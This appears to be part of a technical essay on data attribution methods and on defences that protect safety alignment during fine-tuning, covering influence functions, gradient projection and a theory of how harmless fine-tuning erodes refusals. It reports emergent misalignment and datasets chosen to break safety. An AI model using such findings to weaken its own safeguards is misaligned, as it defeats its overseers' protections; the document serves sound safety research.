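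CurvDelta's permitted space is smaller than CrispEdit's because a direction must have low curvature on both the input and the output side. In the table of four weights, CurvDelta would permit only the last one. Xiao and colleagues report that it balances learning and retention better than the methods they compared it with, on math, programming and removing unwanted knowledge. CurvDelta changes both the permitted space and the way Adam's step stays inside it, so separating their effects would require running CrispEdit's original projection with CurvDelta's way of constraining the step.

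## Which preconditioner tells whether one training example affects another?

Someone who edits a model wants a weight change with few side effects. Someone who audits a model may have the reverse problem: it has already given a strange answer, and they want to know which training examples are responsible. Retraining without each example in turn would tell them, but it could take millions of training runs. Data attribution methods estimate the effect from gradients instead, and many of them use the same formula:

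score = g_test'Pg_train.

Here g_train is the gradient of the loss on one training example, and g_test is the gradient of the loss on the output we want to explain. The score is positive if learning from the example lowered the loss on that output and negative if learning from it raised the loss. The methods differ mainly in P, and each choice of P corresponds to a different hypothetical change to training.

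| P | Hypothetical change |
|---|---|
| identity | one more SGD step on the example |
| Adam's scaling | one more Adam step on the example |
| inverse Hessian, H⁻¹ | give the example less weight and train to the new optimum |
| damped inverse Gauss–Newton matrix, (G + λI)⁻¹ | give the example less weight, but keep the other predictions and the weights close to where they are |

### One more training step

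By the interference formula for SGD, a step on the training example changes the test loss by about −ηg_test'g_train. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) score each training example by summing ηg_test'g_train over the steps that used it. If training uses one example at a time and the steps are small, the scores of all the examples add up to the total fall in test loss that actually occurred during training. Their method, TracIn, approximates each score with a few saved checkpoints.

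Pruthi and colleagues point out that the formula has to change for other optimizers. For Adam, P is roughly the scaling diag(v̂)^(−1/2) described earlier. *LESS* (Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to select training data for a particular skill. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes the method as taking the cosine between the test gradient and the Adam update that a candidate example would cause, then summing the cosines over checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. That update includes momentum, so the candidate's own gradient is only a small part of it.

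Adam's scaling is also awkward to compute after the training step. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, notes that the scaling requires the optimizer's state from the step at which the model used the example. The scaling also has to be applied before any random projection used to compress the gradients, because a projection mixes coordinates that Adam scales separately. AdamW's weight decay is less of a problem. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) shows that it adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it doesn't change their ranking.

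TracIn and LESS both measure the immediate effect of a step and leave out how later training changes that effect. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) gives this omission as one of the main differences from classical influence functions.

### Training again without the example

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a technique from robust statistics to deep learning. The technique estimates how the final weights would change if one training example counted for less.

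Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, with its optimum at θ*. Subtract ε times the loss on one example, and let θ* + Δ be the new optimum. The gradient of L was zero at θ*, so at the new point it is approximately HΔ. The gradient of the new objective must also be zero there, so

HΔ − εg_train ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ εH⁻¹g_train.

Setting ε = 1/N removes the example completely and changes the test loss by about g_test'H⁻¹g_train/N. If this change is positive, removing the example raises the test loss, so the example was helping.

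The inverse Hessian turns a gradient into an update, so this score, unlike the dot product in TracIn, stays the same when we change the units of the parameters. The formula doesn't include the optimizer because, if the loss has only one optimum, every optimizer that converges ends up there.

Removing an example and tracing its training steps can give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose the training data contain the same fact twice and the model learns it perfectly. Removing one copy changes nothing, since the model still learns the fact from the other. TracIn credits both copies for the steps at which the model learned from them. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer their method, and I agree when the goal is to explain how the model learned the fact. But someone who wants to know whether deleting one copy will make the model forget the fact needs the effect of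 removal, which is zero.

### A zero under one preconditioner and not under another

Take a model with two parameters and H = diag(1, 0.01), so that the training data constrain the first parameter much more tightly than the second. Suppose Adam's average squared gradients are also 1 and 0.01, which makes its scaling diag(1, 10). The training example has gradient (1, 1), and we compare it with three test outputs:

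| Test gradient | Identity | Adam's scaling | Inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | −9 | −99 |
| (1, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0 | −9 |
| (1, −0.01) | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each test output has a score of zero under exactly one preconditioner. In the top row, an SGD step affects the output through both parameters, and the two effects cancel. When we remove the example and retrain, the other data keep the first parameter near its old value, but the second moves 100 times as far. An auditor who used the dot product to look for harmful data would miss this example.

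The scores come from the same process, run for different lengths of time. Start at the old optimum and train on the reweighted loss with any fixed preconditioner P:

Δ ← Δ − ηP(HΔ − εg_train).

After one step, Δ is ηεPg_train, which depends on the optimizer. At convergence, HΔ = εg_train, which doesn't involve P. For the test gradient (1, −0.1), plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a score of 0.09 after one step, 0.55 after ten, 0.05 after 100 and −5.3 after 1,000, approaching −9 with further training. Whether the example helps or harms the test output therefore depends on how long the model would have trained without it. But a large network has many optima, and the optimizer affects which one training reaches, so in practice the choice of optimizer can still matter at convergence.

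### How damping changes the geometry

The Hessian of a neural network often has zero or negative eigenvalues, so its inverse may not exist or may not describe a minimum. Researchers usually replace it with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, G + λI. For language models, G equals the Fisher matrix F.

Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue f, the matrix (F + λI)⁻¹ multiplies the gradient's component by 1/(f + λ). This factor is close to 1/f, as in the natural gradient, when λ is much smaller than f. As λ grows much larger than f, the factor approaches 1/λ, which is the same for every such direction, as in Euclidean geometry. Raising λ from zero therefore makes P Euclidean one direction at a time, starting with the directions of lowest curvature.

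With F equal to the H of the example and the test gradient (1, −0.1), the score is

1/(1 + λ) − 0.1/(0.01 + λ).

It is −9 without damping, zero at λ = 0.1 and about +0.4 at λ = 1. People often choose λ to keep the computation stable, but here its value determines whether the training example appears to have helped or harmed the model.

Stopping an iterative solver early has nearly the same effect as damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping a common iterative method of computing (G + λI)⁻¹g after J steps of size α adds about 1/(αJ) to the damping. The resulting P is therefore more Euclidean than the one the user asked for.

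In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC, the Kronecker-factored approximation with corrected eigenvalues, and set the damping term λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. A few large eigenvalues can dominate this mean. For example, if one direction has an eigenvalue of 100 and 999 others have eigenvalues between 0.0001 and 0.001, λ is about 0.01. Without damping, P would weight some of the 999 directions up to ten times as heavily as others, but with damping their weights differ by less than 10%.

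### What influence functions approximate in a neural network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence scores with the results of removing single examples and retraining from scratch. The two agreed closely for logistic regression. For five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

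They traced the disagreement to five sources:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different optimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- Training usually stops before the optimum, so retraining partly measures the effect of training for longer.
- The formula is only a first-order approximation.
- The solver only approximates the product of the inverse matrix and the gradient.

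The starting point, the damping and the incomplete training accounted for most of the disagreement. For most networks, the errors from the first-order approximation and the solver were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate a quantity fairly accurately, but not the one people had meant to estimate.

They call the quantity that the formula does approximate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Starting from the trained weights θ_0, it minimizes

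average D − ε × (loss on the example) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖².

D is the Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs on a training input, the same quantity that CrispEdit limits when it edits facts. To second order, its average is ½Δ'GΔ. Setting the gradient of the whole expression to zero then gives

(G + λI)Δ = εg_train,

which is the damped influence formula. As with CrispEdit, this holds even if training stopped short of an optimum.

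For a language model, the score therefore measures how the test loss changes if we make the model worse at one example while keeping its other training predictions nearly unchanged. It gives little weight to directions that would disturb many predictions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this as favoring influence specific to a concept over directions that "broadly perturb the model".

On the same five networks, the correlation between influence scores and the PBRF was between 0.81 and 0.99. These were small models with only 20 removals each, and for one of them the rank correlation was just 0.52. Still, the scores matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. It is less suitable for an author who wants to know how the model would have turned out without their book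 in the training data. Some later work, including *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), evaluates its estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining, so good results there don't answer the author's question.

### Tests against retraining

Removing one example from a large dataset usually has an effect too small to distinguish from the randomness of training, so most tests remove many at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record its loss or another measurement on a test example. They predict each result by summing the scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results. An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

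*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) raises the possibility that influence scores tolerate some errors in the curvature, in which case better approximations might not justify the extra computation. Wang and colleagues tested this with ASTRA, a method that starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it with a few hundred more iterations. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the influence scores from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, ASTRA with averaging reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The two methods used the same damping and approximated the same P for each task, so the gain suggests that approximating P more accurately helps, although averaging also contributed.

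They also computed scores using only directions above a given curvature, and the LDS fell substantially. This follows from the formula, since inverting a matrix gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Attribution is harder to approximate because it can't ignore those directions, as methods that protect old behavior often can.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting a matrix. They add noise to training so that the weights wander around the trained model, record the losses on the training and test examples as they go, and compute how the losses vary together. If the total training loss is quadratic nearby with Hessian H, and a penalty of strength γ keeps the weights close, their covariance is (H + γI)⁻¹. Each loss varies by about g'Δ, so the covariance of two losses is

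g_test'(H + γI)⁻¹g_train.

This gives P a more intuitive meaning, which is how freely the weights can move without raising the training loss. The estimate also includes higher-order effects that the formula leaves out. On CIFAR-10, the estimate matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, and both beat the plain dot product. On a language model with 14 million parameters, it did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights.

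### Differentiating through the whole of training

Instead of choosing one P, we can calculate how a small change in an example's weight would carry through every later step of training. With SGD, omitting the example from step t changes the final test loss by approximately

η g_test'(I − ηH_T)…(I − ηH_(t+1)) g_train,

where T is the last step, each H is the Hessian at that step, and g_train is the gradient at the time the model used the example. The product of matrices takes the place of P, so there is a different P for each step.

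In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute this derivative exactly, and for Adam they also follow the changes in its two running averages. They removed random 1% samples of the training data and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. The LDS was 0.96 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance.

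These scores aren't comparable with ASTRA's because Wang and colleagues removed half the data and averaged the results over many random seeds, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% and predicted the outcome of one particular run. Methods designed to predict the average model are at a disadvantage in the second test. MAGIC's accuracy declines when 20% of the data are missing, because the derivative describes only small changes. Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the method needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Still, the Gemma result shows that a linear formula can predict retraining almost perfectly in a language model if the matrix between the gradients is right. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released an open-source version in the software library *Bergson*.

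### Does the formula need to match the optimizer?

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the optimizer. They compared two formulas that follow an omission through all the later steps, one assuming SGD and the other AdamW. To check them, they left an example out of a single training step, continued training as before, and measured the final change in the test loss. The numbers are rank correlations with the measured changes:

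| Model | Trained with | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AdamW | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | AdamW | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | AdamW | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| small digit classifier | AdamW | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| small digit classifier | AdamW | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| small digit classifier | SGD | 10⁻³ | 0.05 | 0.71 |
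| small digit classifier | SGD | 10⁻⁵ | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The formula that matches the optimizer does better, whether the model was trained with AdamW or SGD. This is good evidence that the match itself matters, since neither formula does better in both cases. But some of the highest numbers come from easy tests. The digit classifier trained for only 78 steps, and SGD with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ hardly moves the weights in that time.

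Matching the optimizer is also not enough. For Llama at the higher learning rate, even the formula that matched the optimizer reached only 0.28. Deng and colleagues found that most of the remaining error came from approximating each training step to first order. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the omitted example.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They estimate each example's Shapley value, which divides credit among examples according to what each adds to different groups of the others. Under Adam, estimates that assumed SGD had a correlation of about 0.11 with the true contributions, while the correlation for estimates that accounted for Adam exceeded 0.99. But they derived their estimate by redefining an example's contribution with the optimizer's state held fixed. This omits the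 effects an example has by changing Adam's running averages, which the AdamW formula of Deng and colleagues includes.

The practical benefit can be smaller than these correlations suggest. When Deng and colleagues used their scores to choose half of each batch for fine-tuning Llama, switching from the SGD formula to the AdamW formula lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 2.03 to 1.89. When they trained only small added matrices, the same switch lowered it from 1.81 to 1.76. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* similarly concludes from the experiments in LESS that the Adam version is more faithful but the SGD version keeps most of the practical benefit. A rough ranking of examples is enough for selecting data, but finding out whether one example had any effect on a model requires an accurate score.

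### Do high scores pick out the relevant examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether the highest-scoring examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on the full data answered correctly. For each question, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among the removed sentences.

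K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar, which builds P from products of compressed gradients, did best on facts. Setting P to the identity consistently gave the weakest results. Results also depended heavily on what the model was learning. For quantifiers in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples were relevant, compared with at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. BM25, a keyword search that uses no gradients, scored 100% on the reflexive pronouns, so a better P isn't always the most useful improvement.

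The scores may be right even if the percentage is low. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sentences with one name are far more common, and the model may have learned from them which answers are likely. The experiment didn't include retraining the model without the top-scoring sentences, so we can't tell whether it did. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled all the gradients to the same length, which they think gave too much weight to very short texts such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

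### Are influence estimates too fragile for large models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tried. They gave three reasons: we can only approximate the inverse Hessian crudely for large models, fine-tuning may not converge, and a change in parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behavior.

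Later results answer much of the criticism about approximation and convergence. ASTRA's scores improved when it solved for the same P more accurately, and MAGIC doesn't require training to converge. MAGIC's result for Gemma is hard to reconcile with the view that gradient-based estimates can't work in language models. But that test removed a small share of the data from a fine-tuning run, and repeating it many times on the full pretraining of a frontier model would take too much compute. The approximations that are practical at that scale have a weaker record.

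The objection about behavior is harder to answer because it concerns g_test, not P. Most scores use the loss on a fixed text, and that loss can change without changing what the model writes on its own. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that such scores tend to find examples related to generic features of a query, and that measuring the trait of interest directly works better. Replacing g_test with the gradient of such a measurement leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

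*Concept Influence* (2026) checks attribution against behavior in cases of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow data such as insecure code or bad medical advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. Another language model rated the new models from 0 to 100 for traits such as sycophancy. Examples in the same category of bad data differed in how much misalignment they caused, so removing data by category can miss some of the worst examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) also uses attribution to control how much misalignment a fine-tuning dataset produces.

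## Does fine-tuning orthogonal to safety directions leave safety intact?

Training a chat model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer dangerous requests. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages increased their compliance with adversarial prompts fourfold in some settings. Guard models, which other AI systems use as safety filters, can fail in the same way. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes one whose refusal rate fell from 85% to zero after ordinary specialization.

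A natural defence is to find the directions in weight space that refusals depend on and keep every update orthogonal to them. This can work only if the directions are correct at the start and remain correct as the weights change.

### What each defence holds fixed

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeGrad, which at every step compares the gradient from the customer's data with a safety gradient from a small set of harmful prompts. If their dot product is negative, SafeGrad uses a Euclidean projection to remove the conflicting component from the customer's gradient. It then adds the safety gradient and passes the sum to AdamW. The experiments use LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights.

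The Fisher matrix still enters through the safety loss, which is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the current ones on the harmful prompts. After a total update δ, this loss is about ½δ'Fδ, where F is the Fisher matrix on those prompts, and its gradient is Fδ. SafeGrad treats a customer gradient g as conflicting when g'Fδ is negative, which is exactly when a plain gradient step would increase the divergence. Since δ is zero at the start, SafeGrad removes nothing at the first step and responds only after the model has drifted.

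Other defences also work on the raw gradient. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes the components that conflict with a low-dimensional safety subspace. *SafeAnchor* (2026) removes the whole safety component in layers where the Fisher matrix has a large trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), and only part of it in other layers. If Adam is then applied to the modified gradient, it can cancel some of these partial reductions, as it does in continual learning.

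Null-space defences use layer inputs to constrain weight changes, as AlphaEdit does. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each weight change ΔW so that ΔWX = 0, where X is the inputs a layer receives on harmful prompts. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) puts a similar constraint on a small trainable adapter. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) instead projects safety-training updates into the null space of inputs from general tasks, so that learning to refuse does less damage to other abilities.

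SafeLoRA and AsFT seem to keep the component of an update that SafeGrad and the other gradient methods remove. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) says that SafeLoRA projects the finished weight change onto a safety subspace if the change differs too much from its projection, and that AsFT keeps updates aligned with such a subspace at every step.

These methods can all make sense because they use "safety subspace" in two senses. SafeLoRA computes its subspace from the difference between the base and aligned models' weights, so it contains the directions in which alignment moved the weights. The gradient methods search for directions in which changing the weights strongly affects refusals. Suppose alignment changed two weights by (1, 0.1), and the refusal score is 100 times the second weight. The change is almost entirely in the first weight, but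 the refusal score depends only on the second.

CurvDelta, the method that builds its projection into the weights, uses K-FAC curvature instead. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under the K-FAC approximation and to second order, the damage to protected behavior is at most half the sum of κ‖ΔW‖² over the edited layers, where κ measures the curvature left in a layer's permitted space. Updates in the permitted directions can therefore still do a small amount of damage, and doubling the update quadruples the bound. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) repairs the model after fine-tuning. It approximates an inverse Hessian over LoRA's parameters and uses it, much as an influence function does, to raise the loss on harmful answers while preserving task performance.

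| Defence | What it measures | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | dot product of two gradients, recomputed at each step | before AdamW |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | dot product with a low-dimensional safety subspace | before the optimizer |
| SafeAnchor | dot product, with strictness set by the Fisher trace | before the optimizer |
| null-space projection | layer inputs on harmful prompts | on the weight change |
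| AsFT | agreement with a safety subspace | at each training step |
| SafeLoRA | agreement with the weight change from alignment | after training |
| CurvDelta | K-FAC curvature | inside the weights' formula |

A method labelled "Fisher" may not use Fisher geometry. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* proposes a penalty on changes in a guard model's activations, with a "Fisher" weight for each direction. These weights are mean squared activations, computed without gradients, so they measure how active a direction is rather than how much the output depends on it.

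### How a harmless first step could still lead to harm

According to a theory built on the "Alignment Instability Condition," starting fine-tuning orthogonal to safety directions is not enough to keep safety intact. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) summarize the theory in the abstract of *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, although the abstract doesn't match the title. A fuller version from February 2026 contains proofs and experiments.

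The theory assumes that the aligned model already gives the ideal answers to safety-related prompts. The damage from an update δ is then the KL divergence on those prompts, about ½δ'Fδ, with F computed on safety data.

If δ had length η and a random direction in a space of n parameters, the average damage would be η²tr(F)/(2n), where tr(F) is the trace of F. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, and F has 20 equal nonzero eigenvalues and the rest are zero. A random update then does, on average, 0.000002% as much damage as an equally long update inside the sensitive subspace. This is the usual reason for expecting unrelated fine-tuning to be harmless, but fine-tuning updates aren't random, and gradients change during training.

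Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, and let Π be the ordinary projection onto the top d eigenvectors of F. The theory requires three conditions:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the top d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: the length of Πg is at most a small number ε.
- Curvature coupling: the length of F^(1/2)ΠHg is at least γ, where F^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is F.

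The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes when we move along it. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights after time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) are

θ(t) = θ* − tg + ½t²Hg + …

The t term lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, but the t² term has a component inside it. Under F, that component has a length of at least γt²/2, so the damage is about

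½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

The February version states growth of at least order λγ²t⁴, but the λ is a mistake. The definition of γ already contains F^(1/2), so λ is counted twice. The proof in that version's appendix gives the correct form, γ²t⁴.

If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the start, the damage would grow with t² instead. Under the fourth-power law, a model that is a tenth of the way through training has only one ten-thousandth of the final damage, so an early safety check would detect almost no damage.

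### The sensitive directions can move too

The argument accounts for the bending of the training path but mostly treats the sensitive subspace as fixed. A two-parameter example shows why that matters. Let the fine-tuning loss be −θ_1 + θ_1θ_2, and start at (0, 0). The gradient g there is (−1, 0) and Hg is (0, −1), so the path first moves along positive θ_1 and then bends toward negative θ_2. After a short training time t, the weights are about (t, −t²/2).

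Suppose safe behavior depends on a single number z, and the model's output follows a normal distribution with mean z and standard deviation 1. If z starts at zero, the damage from changing it is z²/2. We compare two formulas, z = θ_2 and z = θ_2 + ½θ_1². At the starting point, both have the Fisher matrix diag(0, 1) and satisfy all three conditions with λ = γ = 1 and ε = 0.

| Leading damage for small t | z = θ_2 | z = θ_2 + ½θ_1² |
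|---|---|---|
| no projection | t⁴/8 | t⁸/128 |
| projection fixed at the start | 0 | t⁴/8 |
| projection recomputed continuously | 0 | 0 |

With the first formula, the fourth-power law holds and a fixed projection prevents all the damage. With the second, the bend in the path cancels the bend in the output, so the damage is far smaller than the law predicts. Here a fixed projection increases the damage, because it removes the movement in θ_2 that keeps z near zero.

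In general, the second-order change in an output has one part from the curvature of the path and another from the curvature of the output as a function of the weights. The constant γ measures only the first part. Using nonlinear coordinates changes the split between the two parts but not their sum along a given path. An appendix to the February version allows for a rotating subspace, but it requires γ to exceed a constant that depends on how fast the subspace rotates. The fourth-power law needs this extra condition, which excludes the second formula.

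The last row of the table suggests that a defence can keep the protected outputs from changing if it continuously recomputes the protected directions and keeps the actual movement orthogonal to them. Finite steps introduce some error, but it shrinks with the learning rate. Exact null-space defences, like AlphaEdit, protect the stored inputs however large the change is, so curvature can't undo that protection.

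It isn't clear how fast the sensitive directions move in practice. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning concentrates Fisher sensitivity in the feed-forward blocks of late layers, whereas before it was spread more evenly. This changes the Fisher matrix that a fixed defence relies on.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, provide some evidence in the other direction. Their method, GOAL, is meant to stop models from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. It computes a ten-dimensional refusal subspace from gradients on harmful prompts and projects it out of the gradients on those harmless questions. The subspace stayed fixed for five epochs (passes through the data). The condition under which the projection should help held for 69.5% to 76.1% of the test questions, with no downward trend.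 A fixed subspace can apparently remain useful over five epochs, at least for this purpose.

### Do real models meet the conditions?

The February version tests whether sensitivity is low-rank using gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests with safe and unsafe replies. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrices fall off sharply. But the formula for these matrices uses one gradient per answer, so each matrix has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the data. Without a comparison dataset, we can't tell how much of the drop has to do with safety.

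Chen and colleagues ran the comparison that is missing here. They computed 200 gradients for each of three groups and measured how much of the total squared length lay in the top ten directions:

| Prompts and answers | Share in top ten directions | After subtracting the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| harmless prompts, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| harmless prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

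Refusals resemble one another, which concentrates the gradients considerably even without harmful prompts, and harmful prompts concentrate them further. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by repairing models that had been trained on harmful data. Twenty directions from a safety gradient were enough to restore safety to its earlier level. Low-rank sensitivity therefore has decent support, but these experiments use ordinary gradient directions, which depend on the units of the weights.

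The evidence on initial orthogonality is mixed. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the safety gradient and the gradient from harmless customer data. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. Zhang and colleagues report that safety and task subspaces are often negatively correlated. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) compares how fine-tuning moves internal activations, rather than weights, with a direction that points back toward the model's earlier training. The cosine was already 0.43 after the first update and reached 0.65 by step 20. Curvature isn't needed to explain an overlap that appears immediately, though a direction in activation space is not the same as an eigenvector of F.

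These cosines also leave out the optimizer. With a fixed preconditioner P, the path becomes

θ(t) = θ* − tPg + ½t²PHPg + …,

so Pg has to be orthogonal to the sensitive directions, not g. As shown earlier, Adam's scaling can turn an orthogonal gradient into an update that isn't orthogonal. The damage then grows with t² from the first step. Plain gradient flow may therefore make fine-tuning look safer than it is under Adam.

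Chen and colleagues measured this effect in GOAL. After projection and AdamW's scaling, between 3.6% and 4.7% of the step's length lay in the refusal subspace. Their figures imply roughly 26% to 33% without projection, so projection still removed most of that component. They left out momentum, and even a component with a small Euclidean length can do substantial damage. If the sensitive directions have 1,000 times the curvature of the others, a component with 4% of the length contributes 0.04² × 1,000 = 1.6 units of damage, compared with about 1 unit from the rest of the step.

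The curvature coupling condition distinguishes this theory from simpler ones, but the February version doesn't measure it and describes the calculation as computationally prohibitive. But we can estimate Hg without the whole Hessian by computing the gradient at θ and at θ + hg for a small number h, subtracting the first from the second, and dividing by h. Comparing the result with gradients on safety data would give an estimate of γ for a particular fine-tuning job.

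The experiments don't test the fourth-power law either, because they compare finished models. A test would have to track the KL divergence on safety prompts during a short run with small steps. When t doubles, the divergence should grow sixteenfold if the law holds, and fourfold if the overlap was there from the start.

### Does the overlap score predict the damage?

The February version does test whether ½δ'Fδ helps to explain which datasets are dangerous. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion on seven datasets. Another language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

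| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random math problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected instructions (Alpaca Top 100) | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
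| risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The overlap score is δ'Fδ, where δ is the finished weight change after compression and F is a Fisher matrix compressed in the same way. When the researchers trained all the weights, bad advice and harmful answers scored clearly higher than the ordinary datasets, but Alpaca Top 100 was not clearly separate from them. Other researchers had picked the Alpaca Top 100 instructions from a harmless dataset for their power to break safety. The result is awkward because the theory is meant to explain exactly such cases, whereas bad medical advice is a less surprising cause of bad behavior.

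Training on the math problems made Qwen almost as harmful as training on the bad advice did, even though the ordinary datasets had substantially lower overlap scores. The score seems to separate categories of data better than it predicts the resulting harm. The math problems had little effect on Llama, though the researchers trained it at half the learning rate they used for Qwen.

Under LoRA, score and harm had no clear relation. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original weights less informative. They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA runs on Llama ended with harmfulness at 1.10, just below the starting 1.11.

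Compression could have distorted the scores. The method reduces each weight change to 4,096 numbers, which typically gives two orthogonal vectors a cosine of about 0.016, nearly as large as the 0.02 that Yi and colleagues measured between real gradients. A large update can therefore get a high score without any true overlap.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested subspaces of the kind that SafeLoRA uses. They computed how alignment had changed each weight matrix in five Llama and Qwen models, then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of that change. They compared these with random directions. They also built a second set of subspaces from models trained only on safe answers.

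They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and projected the finished updates onto the subspaces. Harmful updates didn't have more of their squared length in the main directions than useful ones, as they would have if those directions were specific to safety. The share grew in proportion to the number of directions and was about the same for random ones. But the main directions had a stronger effect on behavior. Keeping only the part of a math update that lay in them improved math more than keeping an equally large random part, and keeping that part of a harmful update made the model more harmful.

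The researchers next trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the main directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did math accuracy. Math accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. When they directly compared updates from safety, harmful and useful training, the safety and harmful updates were never the pair that overlapped most.

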